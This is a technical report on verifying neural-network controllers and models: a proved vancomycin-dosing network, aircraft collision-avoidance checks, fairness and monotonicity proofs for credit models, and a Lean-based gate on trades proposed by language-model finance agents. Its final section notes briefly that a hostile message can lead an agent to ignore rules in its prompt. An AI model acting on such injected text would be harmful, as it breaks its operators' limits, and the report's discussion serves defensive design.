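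In the example, the total concentration falls to about 7.3 mg/L by the next dose, so the network may give up to 818 mg then. The 12-hour interval is much longer than the 2.56 hours a dose takes to peak. With doses every 2 hours, the concentration from an earlier dose could still be rising when the next one arrived, and the argument would fail.

The Rocq proof treats f as an arbitrary function, so the theorem would also apply to a dosing table that obeyed the rule. The proof uses the same f for every dose, with temperature and white cell count fixed at their initial values, although both change as an infection develops. Sirman and colleagues argue that these changes do not matter, and they are right as long as the values stay in the checked range. The induction needs only that each dose obeys the rule, and Marabou checked the rule for every combination of temperature and white cell count in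 that range.

### Why a network verifier cannot do this alone

Marabou checks one pass through the network, from five numbers to one dose. The drug concentration 12 hours later depends on the drug equation, which is outside the network. A user could chain copies of the network together, with arithmetic between them to model the drug, but 24 days of treatment would take 48 copies and more than 9,000 ReLU units. Even if Marabou could handle that many, the result would cover only those 48 doses.

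Closed-loop verifiers calculate a range of states the system could be in after one step, pass that range through the network and the equations, and repeat. To be sound, the ranges have to be slightly too large, and each step's excess carries over to the next.

In the drug example, a network that obeys the rule might give 1,292 mg to a patient with no drug in the blood and nothing to a patient at 20 mg/L. A tool that kept only separate ranges for the level (0 to 20 mg/L) and the dose (0 to 1,292 mg) would have to allow for the highest level and the highest dose together, and would report a possible level of 40 mg/L. Real tools track much of the connection between level and dose, but some error remains at each step. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), such tools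 rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps.

Because of the invariant, Marabou only has to check the rule for a single dose, without following a patient through time. The induction in Rocq then extends the result to all the other doses.

### Vehicle, the link between Marabou and Rocq

Marabou's check and Rocq's proof must be about the same property. If the user wrote the rule separately for each program, a misplaced sign in one copy could make the proof rely on a property that Marabou never checked, even if both programs worked correctly.

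Vehicle is a small language for specifying properties of networks. The user writes a property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq. It can also turn the property into a loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, so that the network learns to satisfy it.

Vehicle also lets the user write the property in ordinary clinical units. The network was trained on rescaled inputs, in which a temperature of 38 °C might appear as 0.4, so Vehicle includes the rescaling in the query. The specification covers concentrations from 0 to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. The user supplies the patient's constants, such as the absorption rate, as parameters when running the check.

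Vehicle exports the network to Rocq as an opaque function, without its weights, and exports Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. For Rocq and the proof assistant Agda, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so a later check can detect that someone has replaced the network since Marabou examined it.

Daggitt and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the network outside the proof assistant. Networks can have millions of weights, and earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra ran into problems of scale. Those attempts supported three types of operation, while PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has about 3,500. Proof assistants also lack tools for training. But keeping the network outside means that users have to trust Vehicle's translation as well as the proof assistant's kernel.

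### The general method and a car in the wind

Daggitt and colleagues, who include several of the people behind *Vancomycert*, present the dosing device as one instance of a general method. Let N be the network, S(N) the software that calls it and W(S(N)) the physical system around them. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, one finds a property ψ of the network and proves two things:

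ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the first and a proof assistant proves the second. For the dosing device, Φ is the limit on concentration at all times and ψ is the rule for one dose.

Finding ψ is the creative step. It has to be strong enough to imply Φ, simple enough for the verifier, and true of the network. The authors illustrate this with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor misjudges the car's position by at most 0.25. A network adjusts the steering on the basis of its last two readings, x₀ and x₁. To prove that the car never leaves the road, it is enough that

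|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved the step from this property to the safety of the car in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

The drug level changes continuously, so its proof needs derivatives, limits and bounds on exponentials, while the car moves in discrete steps and its proof needs little beyond arithmetic. This is why the drug proof exists only in Rocq, which has a mature library for analysis. The script is about 1,200 lines long and uses roughly 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. The formula for each dose gives negative values before the patient takes it, so the model uses the larger of zero and the formula, and the authors had to add a result about the derivative of the larger of two functions. They believe their safety proof is the first in a general-purpose proof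 assistant to show that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever.

The constants in the exported Rocq file are placeholders without units: kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, a limit of 30 and an interval of 2. If the interval stands for 12 hours, the drug's half-life would be about 1.2 hours, and if the time unit is an hour, it would be 12 minutes. The review *Recent Advances in the Development of Semisynthetic Glycopeptide Antibiotics* puts the half-life of vancomycin in healthy adults at 6 to 12 hours. The limit is just as hard to interpret, because *Vancomycert* defines its patients by concentrations in millimoles per litre, and 30 millimoles of vancomycin per litre is about 44 grams per litre. The proof is valid for any positive constants with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but Marabou checked the network only for the values above. Before a hospital could rely on the result, someone would have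 to choose realistic values, check the network again and possibly retrain it.

### VerSAILLE: starting from a proved controller

*Vancomycert* derives its invariant from the drug equation. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had already obtained guarantees that hold for unlimited time in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, instead starts from control engineers' existing safety proof for a system without a network.

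Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, which can include differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. Engineers can use the logic to prove that a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each situation, is safe. For a car following another at constant speed, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only when the gap and the speeds satisfy certain conditions.

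VerSAILLE derives a specification for a network from the proof. In every situation covered by the envelope's invariant, the network must choose an action that the envelope permits. If a verifier confirms this, the safety proof also applies to the network. The rule c + K·f(c) ≤ L has the same role in the dosing case, since it permits any dose up to (L − c)/K.

Drug concentration changes in proportion to the dose, so the rule for the dosing network is linear. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the conditions on the car contain products of variables, which standard verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations. It has a standard verifier search for violations, then uses an exact solver to discard those the approximation created. A ReLU network is linear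 within each suspect region, so the exact solver only has to handle a few input variables, not the whole network.

They tested it on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, a different set from the ones Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex. There is one network for each advisory the pilot may have received before, and each has 270 ReLU units. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the eight networks are safe and six are not. Proving the two safe took about 20 minutes each. For each of the other six, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of violations, and the number of regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428. In one violation, the previous advice was to climb, the network's advice is to reverse and descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

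The guarantee for the two safe networks excludes the advisory "clear of conflict" and holds only for aircraft in level flight. A less thorough search with climbing or descending aircraft found violations in those networks too. In another test, a network steering an airship performed very well in simulation but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

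In VerSAILLE, a verifier checks the network and a separate theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks the envelope. Daggitt and colleagues point out that only a mathematical argument on paper connects the two results, and no program checks that both tools used the same specification. *Vancomycert* uses Vehicle to close this gap, although its axiom still depends on Marabou's result being correct. This approach worked because its rule is linear. Vehicle can express the polynomial conditions of the aircraft and car problems, but it cannot yet pass them to the solvers that handle them.

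### The theorem compared with a patient

The specification was meant to prevent overdoses, but a patient could still receive one in several ways even if the proof is correct.

The total in the theorem includes only the doses the network gives. It excludes any vancomycin already in the patient's blood from earlier treatment, although that amount influences the first dose. Sirman and colleagues drop this initial amount in the first step of the induction, where they need only the weaker claim about the new dose.

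If the illustrative patient starts at 19 mg/L, the first dose can be at most 65 mg. Twelve hours later the true level is about 6.2 mg/L, but the total in the theorem is only 0.4. A controller that used that total could give 1,264 mg, which would raise the real concentration to about 24 mg/L, above the limit of 20. A controller that received a fresh blood measurement before each dose would avoid this mistake, because the rule holds for whatever level it is given. The gap is therefore in the theorem and not necessarily in the device. The theorem could probably be repaired by adding the starting drug to the total as one more term that decays with time, provided that the patient has already absorbed it.

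The theorem assumes that the controller knows the concentration exactly, but blood measurements have some error. The car proof, by contrast, allows for a faulty sensor. Adding the largest possible measurement error to c would keep the rule linear but make the doses smaller.

The volume V also differs between patients. The simulation that produced the training data adjusted it for age and weight, but the specification uses a single value because dividing the dose by a weight-dependent volume would make the rule nonlinear. So Marabou checks weights from 50 to 100 kg using the same volume for all of them.

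At 10 mg/L, the rule permits a 646 mg dose for the illustrative patient. The table shows what happens after that dose when one assumption at a time is wrong. The limit is 20 mg/L.

| Situation | Highest concentration reached |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 18.0 mg/L |
| The test reads 10 mg/L but the true level is 13 | 20.5 mg/L |
| The drug goes into a vein over one hour | 21.3 mg/L |
| The volume is 35 litres, not 50 | 22.2 mg/L |

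A user could allow for differences between patients by checking the network against the worst case of smallest volume, fastest absorption and slowest elimination. Each of these raises K, so a network that passed would also be safe for everyone else, though it would give most patients less than they could tolerate.

The third row of the table matters most for vancomycin, because the model describes a drug that patients swallow. According to the FDA label for the capsules, *VANCOCIN® (vancomycin hydrochloride) capsules, for oral use*, the drug does not normally pass from the gut into the blood, and the capsules work only against certain gut infections. For septicemia, a severe blood infection, the FDA label covers the injected form. A drug that enters a vein skips absorption and reaches a higher peak, so the oral equation underestimates that peak.

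Sirman and colleagues present the method as suitable for any oral drug, and the equation would be a reasonable start for one that the gut absorbs well. An infusion also produces a single peak concentration proportional to the dose, so the same proof should work with a different formula.

Even with the right formula, a single-compartment model fits vancomycin poorly. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for the injected drug reports average concentrations of 63 mg/L at the end of a one-hour infusion of 1 gram, 23 mg/L two hours after the infusion ends, and 8 mg/L eleven hours after it ends. These figures imply an elimination rate constant (kₑ) of about 0.5 per hour over the first two hours and about 0.12 per hour over the next nine, so no single rate fits both periods. The usual explanation is that the drug first spreads from the blood into other tissues, and modeling this requires more compartments.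 Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are more accurate but chose the simpler one to keep the proof manageable.

The same figures give reason to doubt the limit itself. One gram every 12 hours is a standard adult dose on the FDA label, and it raises the average patient's concentration to 63 mg/L. That is about three times the 20 mg/L limit in the example, and twice the 30 in the Rocq file if that means milligrams per litre. A limit that applies at every moment would forbid ordinary treatment unless it were above 63 mg/L. A doctor might care more about how long the concentration stays high, or about its level just before the next dose, and either would need a different specification.

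The theorem also does not rule out ineffective treatment. A network that always gave 0.0005 units of the drug would satisfy every property in the specification, though it would never cure anyone. The dose could not be exactly zero, because a workaround for Marabou's trouble with strict inequalities requires it to be positive.

A minimum would be about as easy to state as the maximum. In the example, 30% of the current level remains after 12 hours and each milligram of a new dose still contributes 0.0067 mg/L, so the rule

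0.30·c + 0.0067·f(c) ≥ 5

would keep the level at 5 mg/L or more until the next dose. This is linear too, and it is compatible with the maximum: at a current level of 5 mg/L, any dose from about 520 to 970 mg satisfies both. The harder part is deciding when the minimum should apply, since a patient who has recovered should stop receiving the drug.

Nobody has measured how well the network's doses work, even in simulated patients. Sirman and colleagues state that they did not evaluate this because they built the network to show that one could satisfy the specification. The proof also does not cover patients whose temperature exceeds 40 °C or whose white cell count falls outside the checked range, which can happen in the severe infections that require vancomycin.

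Checking the network may not be necessary for this rule. Because the Rocq theorem holds for any function that obeys c + K·f(c) ≤ L, a few lines of code could compute (L − c)/K before each dose and reduce anything larger to that amount. The doses would then satisfy the rule whatever the network recommended. The code could also use each patient's own volume, since it would only have to calculate with it, not prove anything about it. This is a shield, like the one in the sepsis work. Verifying the network in advance avoids relying on an extra component at the bedside, and it would reveal a network that had learned to recommend dangerous doses, which a cap would hide. A cap would be harder to apply in the aircraft case, because the permitted actions depend on several variables at once and unsafe advice has no obvious smaller version to replace it.

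## Credit models: proving monotonicity and equal treatment

The dosing proof needed an equation for the patient's body, and many of its weaknesses came from that equation. A proof about a credit model needs no such equation, because the model makes one decision at a time. It takes a short list of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and returns a score or a decision. Each input has a name, a unit and a plausible range, so people can write rules about it directly.

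Two common rules for credit models are monotonicity and equal treatment, which researchers also call individual fairness. Monotonicity means that a risk score never falls as debt or another risk factor rises. Checking equal treatment means changing a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, and seeing whether the decision changes (a flip test).

### Rules about pairs of applicants

Let r(x) be the risk score of applicant x, f(x) the decision, and X the set of applicants the rule covers. Monotonicity in feature i requires that, for all x and x′ in X,

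if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, then r(x) ≤ r(x′).

Equal treatment requires that, for all x and x′ in X,

if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every unprotected feature j, then f(x) = f(x′).

Both rules compare two applicants, so the verifier works on two joined copies of the network that share every input except the one that may differ. To check monotonicity, it searches for a pair of applicants with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and r(x) > r(x′). To check equal treatment, it searches for a pair in which one applicant is approved and the other is refused. These conditions are linear in the inputs and outputs, so the verifier can handle the joined network like any other.

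*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) proves that the joined network has such an input exactly when the original treats some pair unequally. Both checks are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), so no known method is fast on every network.

### A fault outside the test data

Take a network that scores risk from a single input, the debt ratio d, which is the share of an applicant's income that goes on debt payments and runs from 0 to 1:

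r(d) = ReLU(d) − 2·ReLU(d − 0.8)

Up to d = 0.8, the second unit outputs 0, so r(d) = d. Above 0.8, r(d) = d − 2(d − 0.8) = 1.6 − d, which falls as debt rises. The risk score is 0.8 at d = 0.8 and 0.6 at d = 1, so the network gives a lower risk score to an applicant who spends all of their income on debt than to one who spends 80% of it.

If the lender has never lent to anyone with a ratio of 0.8 or more, its records contain no such applicants. The score rises with debt for every pair of applicants in the records, so no test on those records can reveal the fault.

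A verifier looks for d ≤ d′ with r(d) > r(d′). The first unit needs no split because d is never negative, so only the second unit in each copy matters:

- If both ratios are at most 0.8, the violation requires d > d′, which contradicts d ≤ d′.
- If d is at most 0.8 and d′ is above it, the violation requires d > 1.6 − d′, and d = 0.8 with d′ = 1 satisfies this.
- If both are above 0.8, the violation requires 1.6 − d > 1.6 − d′, which is true whenever d < d′.

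The remaining combination has d above 0.8 and d′ below 0.8, which again contradicts d ≤ d′. The verifier returns a pair such as 0.8 and 1. The first case also proves that the score is monotone for ratios up to 0.8, so the lender could keep the network and have a person review applicants with higher ratios.

### How often equal treatment holds

Equal treatment has been easier to disprove than to prove. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify, an earlier tool based on an SMT solver, found 19 of 25 classifiers unfair, left 6 undecided and verified none. An "unfair" result alone does not help a lender much, because one pair of applicants treated unequally among trillions produces the same result as constant discrimination. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) therefore measures how much of the input space a network treats fairly.

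FairQuant, their tool, divides the possible applicants into regions. For each region, it computes a range that must contain the network's output for every applicant in one group, and another range for their counterparts in the other group. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, every pair in the region gets the same decision. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair gets different decisions. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the region along the feature that most influences the output and repeats the check on each half. In regions produced by 15 or more successive halvings, it also tests up to ten random pairs, and if it finds an unfair one, it stops and counts the region as undecided. It also counts a region as undecided if 20 halvings don't resolve it, so the share it certifies is a lower bound.

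Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The output ranges for the whole input space straddle the hiring threshold, so FairQuant splits on the interview score. The network hires everyone with a score of 4 or 5, which certifies 12 pairs, or 40%. A further split certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include a violation in which the network hires a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience.

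They then ran FairQuant on 32 trained networks, including Fairify's 25, on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden units | Inputs certified fair | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 5 | 9 to 124 | 32.7% to 99.8% | 0.3 to 32 seconds |
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18 to 300 | 83.7% to 96.4% | 0.4 to 71 seconds |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19.1% to 91.1% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
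| Compas reoffending, race | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97.3% to 98.2% | 0.01 to 101 seconds |

FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks, including the six that Fairify had left undecided. Fairify often ran for its full 30 minutes without certifying anything.

Only the German dataset concerns lending, and its highest certified shares need careful interpretation. The two networks with over 99% certified are 70.7% and 69.3% accurate. About 30% of the applicants are bad risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and would pass every flip test. The three more accurate networks, at 72.7% to 75.3%, have certified shares between 33% and 58%.

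The result for the 10,000-unit network in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. For each Compas network, the share of unfair inputs equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, which implies that the whole space contains only 625 pairs, few enough for a computer to run the network on all of them. The German credit data has 20 inputs and over 435 trillion possible applicants, so a proof can cover cases that would be impractical to test one by one.

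The percentages give every combination of inputs equal weight, but real applicants are not spread evenly, so a certified share can overstate or understate a network's fairness. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. In their Adult network, changing age altered the answer for 21.6% of the people in the dataset but only 3.7% of randomly generated ones. In their German credit network, changing gender altered the answer for 2.6% of the people in the dataset and 7.4% of the random ones. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight each region by how common its applicants are, which would require an estimate of the population.

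### Repairing an unfair network

Ma and colleagues then change a trained network until it provably treats a chosen set of applicants fairly. Their method, ProF, takes 100 applicants from the training data and, for each one, the set of all counterparts who differ in the protected attribute. It first adjusts the earlier layers to reduce variation within each set in the values reaching the last layer. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each set entirely on one side of the decision threshold. Any solution proves equal treatment for those 100 sets.

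Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the average share of unfairly treated applicants changed as follows:

| Applicants | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 chosen for repair | 9.22% | 0% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random combinations | 4.79% | 0.33% |

Only the first row is a guarantee; the other two are measurements, which suggest that the repair also works well for applicants it did not cover. The method took 18 seconds on average. Retraining on copies of the data with the protected attribute flipped took about one second, but it left 3.56% of the 100 applicants unfairly treated, and in the German network it raised the share treated unfairly by gender from 3% to 7%.

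Repair lowered accuracy by an average of 2.27 percentage points. The German network, which by its accuracy appears to be the 50-unit one that Kim and colleagues tested, fell from 72.67% to 69.67%, again about the score of a model that approves everyone. After repair, Ma and colleagues found no unfair pairs in the German data. The repair could have produced both results by teaching the network to give nearly everyone the same answer. Counting how many applicants the repaired network refuses would show whether this happened.

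Zhang and Sun instead start from a network that a verifier has proved fair, which is easy when the network does not yet need to be accurate. For German credit, this proof took 2.3 minutes. They then train the network while randomly changing the protected attribute in the data, in proportions chosen so that the updates favour no group. Their argument gives good reason to expect the trained network to be fair, but it relies on averages over the random changes and on a linear approximation for small updates. A lender who wanted a proof for every pair would still have to run a verifier on the trained network.

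### Monotonicity from bounds on derivatives

Monotonicity can also be checked without joining two copies, because a smooth function rises with an input wherever its derivative with respect to that input is positive. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) uses this fact in an algorithm called LipVor. The algorithm needs a number L such that the derivative never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the derivative has a positive value g at some point, it is also positive at every point closer than g/L.

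Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, that L = 2, and that the derivative is 0.6 at both x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. The derivative must then be positive within 0.3 of each point, and these two intervals cover the whole range. With more inputs, the regions are balls. LipVor adds points until the balls fill the space or it finds a point where the derivative is below a small positive value ε.

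The method suits networks with smooth units such as tanh. The derivative of a ReLU network jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant L. A smooth network can fail the test and still obey the lending rule, because the derivative is zero where the score stays level as debt rises.

Polo-Molina and colleagues give credit scoring as a motivation but tested LipVor on other problems. One network, with 10 hidden units, predicted the temperature of a heated rod, which should rise with time. LipVor certified 66.2% of the input space and found 36 counterexamples. After the network was trained further on those counterexamples, LipVor certified it in 581 steps. A second network, with two layers of five units, rated 488 job candidates from four psychologists' scores, and LipVor certified it in 423 steps.

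The main obstacle is the number of inputs. The paper gives an upper limit on the number of steps, which is about 34,000 for the four-input job network. With 20 inputs, as in the German credit data, and the other values unchanged, the limit rises to about 5 × 10²⁷. Actual runs may need far fewer steps, as the job network did, but a result on four inputs is weak evidence that the method would work on a full credit application.

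### Models that are monotone by design

A lender can avoid these checks by choosing a model that cannot break the rule. Gradient boosting, a common method for credit scoring, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Popular software for it can require that no tree's output fall as a given feature rises. The sum of the trees then never falls either, so the whole model is monotone in that feature. Lenders often feed such models summaries of an applicant's history, such as the highest recent balance. Tan (2026) points out in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that the guarantee extends to the whole pipeline if each summary also never falls as the raw figures rise.

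The simplest design for a ReLU network forbids negative weights on anything that depends on the debt ratio. This rules out the −2 in the example above, but it also rules out some harmless models, because the slope of a ReLU network without negative weights can never decrease as its input rises. Such a network could not represent ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.8), which rises to 0.8 and then stays level. Tan lists several designs that remove this limitation, for instance by combining units that level off with units that do not.

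Models that are monotone by design stay monotone every time the lender retrains them, whereas a certificate covers only one set of weights. Certification lets the designer choose any network, but the finished network may fail the check.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much accuracy boosted trees, rather than neural networks, lose under a monotonicity constraint. It compared constrained and unconstrained models in three software libraries, using AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The table shows how much worse the constrained models were relative to the unconstrained ones.

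| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The monotonicity constraint barely reduced predictive performance on the large consumer datasets. On the Polish data it made the predicted probabilities much worse, which matters to a bank that uses them to set prices or capital reserves. Koklev suggests that some of the 41 constraints may conflict with how the Polish companies fail. If so, the specification was wrong, as it was for the aircraft networks, where Reluplex found "violations" that turned out to be acceptable.

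Tan objects to comparisons of this kind because lenders who use constrained trees already have guaranteed monotonicity, and argues that the useful question is which monotone model predicts best. In Tan's tests on synthetic data, a learned monotone summary of an applicant's history usually performed as well as hand-made ones, and better when the hand-made ones covered the wrong time spans.

Equal treatment is even easier to build in. A model that does not receive the protected attribute passes the flip test automatically. If the model already uses the attribute, the lender can run it once for each possible value and take the most favourable decision, so that applicants who differ only in that attribute get the same result. Because both methods are so easy, passing the flip test may not establish much.

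### Proxies, groups and impossible applicants

Other features can stand in for the protected one. If a city's neighbourhoods are divided by race, a model that refuses everyone from certain postcodes discriminates by race in effect, yet it passes the flip test because changing only an applicant's race does not change their postcode.

A decision is counterfactually fair, in the causal sense that Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing for everything else that would have changed as a result, such as the postcode. Checking this requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other features, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that such models are hard to build accurately. Given one, a verifier could in principle compare each applicant with their counterpart in the other group, but the proof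 would be only as reliable as the causal model.

Ma and colleagues propose a more modest extension that lets counterparts also differ slightly in one other feature, such as the amount of credit. After repair, their networks treated all 100 chosen applicants fairly by this standard too. The standard allows for some small differences between similar people, but it does not cover everyone similar to a given applicant.

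Group fairness is a separate property. One common form requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income, and 50% of men and 30% of women earn that much. The lender passes the flip test but fails group fairness. It could lower the threshold for women until it approved 50% of them, but then a woman just above the new threshold would get a loan that a man with the same income would not. The two properties can therefore conflict when incomes differ between groups, and a proof of one may be evidence against the other. Group fairness also depends on who applies, so checking it requires a model of the population as well as the network.

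Some pairs of applicants compared in a proof could not exist. For example, changing an applicant's age from 60 to 20 can leave 35 years of employment unchanged. In the German credit data, one field combines sex with marital status. Changing it from "male, single" to "female, divorced/separated/married" changes both, so a different decision might not be due to sex.

A fairness rule proved for every combination of inputs also holds for real applicants, even if some combinations are impossible. But the impossible combinations make some counterexamples irrelevant and distort the percentages. Users can exclude many impossible applicants by adding conditions to the specification, for example that years of employment cannot exceed age minus 14. This condition is linear, so standard verifiers can handle it, but someone has to think of each condition.

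### What lenders must show in 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. The flip test is closer to disparate treatment, and group fairness is closer to disparate impact.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that under the new rule the act creates no liability for disparate impact, and that the bureau had already turned its supervision to direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate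 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the act.

The change brings federal credit rules closer to the property that verifiers can check, but a lender whose model passes the flip test can still face legal risk. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep looking for discrimination by proxy, which the flip test misses. It adds that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgages, and under many state laws.

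In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators also replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), it covers conventional AI models, which would include credit-scoring networks, but not generative or agentic AI. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards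 and that banks will not face criticism for departing from it. A proof of monotonicity may therefore help a US bank show that its model is sound, but this guidance does not require one. Tan likewise describes strict monotonicity in every input as a commitment the paper adopts, "not a regulatory mandate".

The European Union comes closer to requiring monotonicity. Polo-Molina and colleagues cite Article 179 of its Capital Requirements Regulation, which requires the estimates of banks' internal rating models to be plausible and intuitive. The European Banking Authority expects banks to assess the economic relationship between each risk driver and the model's output. Under that standard, a bank would find it hard to defend a score that worsens as an applicant's credit history improves, but it could comply with ordinary analysis instead of a proof. EU data protection law also requires lenders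 to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit decisions, as Koklev notes. In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, so a lender whose model passes the flip test may still have to justify unequal results between groups.

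## Language-model agents in finance checked against written rules

Unlike a credit network, which takes a fixed list of numbers, a large language model accepts any text. It also has billions of weights, far more than a neural network verifier can handle. Firms that want to use one as an agent, a program that takes actions as well as writes text, therefore check its output instead of verifying the model. When the agent proposes a trade or drafts an answer, a separate program checks it against formalised rules before it takes effect.

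The shield in the sepsis work checked doses in a similar way, but its rule came from a mathematical model of patients. A financial rule usually starts as a sentence in a company document or a regulation and has to be translated into logic. In autoformalisation, an AI system does the translation.

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains that an agent's actions should be checked where software calls tools on the language model's behalf. The model can affect the outside world only through these calls, so a check there covers every action. Rules in the model's instructions are weaker, because the model can make mistakes or read a hostile message that leads it to ignore them. The finance agent in *VERAFI* (2025) has formalised rules in its prompt as guidance. They may improve its reasoning, but nothing stops it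 from giving an answer that breaks them.

### Each order as a theorem

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a check of this kind for trading agents. A compliance officer writes a limit in English, and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving AI, translates it into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, a program intercepts it, looks up facts such as the firm's capital, and writes a Lean statement that the order satisfies the rules. The order goes to the market only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that statement.

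Rashie's sample rule forbids trades above 10% of the firm's "available daily capital". Suppose the firm has $80 million and the agent wants to buy 50,000 shares at $200. One way to formalise the rule is

shares × price ≤ capital / 10,

so the statement to prove is 10,000,000 ≤ 8,000,000. It is false, no proof exists, and the order stops. An order for 40,000 shares would give 8,000,000 ≤ 8,000,000, which is true, and it would go through because the rule forbids only trades that exceed the limit.

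Lean's kernel checks proofs but does not find them. Rashie writes that the slow work of generating proofs is done in advance, but nobody can prove a statement about an order before the order exists. Comparing two numbers causes little delay, because Lean can evaluate both sides automatically. A rule that required searching for a proof would make the agent wait while prices moved.

### The 5-microsecond figure

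Rashie gives the time per verification as about 5 microseconds and concludes that the protocol is fast enough for high-frequency trading. The figure comes from AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, a 2024 article about Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access permissions, and is not a timing of the protocol. Amazon's engineers had written a model of Cedar in Lean and were comparing it with the production code on millions of random inputs. The Lean model took 5 microseconds on average to evaluate one input, and the production code took 7. In that time, the compiled model decided whether to allow a request, and no kernel checked a proof. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the models took 185 seconds.

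Rashie predicts that firms using the protocol will be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" but reports no measurements of its performance, including how often Aristotle mistranslates a financial rule. Rashie plans to measure this later in a "shadow mode", in which the system would judge trades after they were made and staff would compare its verdicts with human compliance reviews.

### An order that is neither proved nor disproved

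The protocol labels an order "Proven" if the kernel verifies it and "Refuted" otherwise. But a failed proof does not show that a statement is false. Refuting the claim that the order is within the limit requires a proof of the opposite, here 10,000,000 > 8,000,000.

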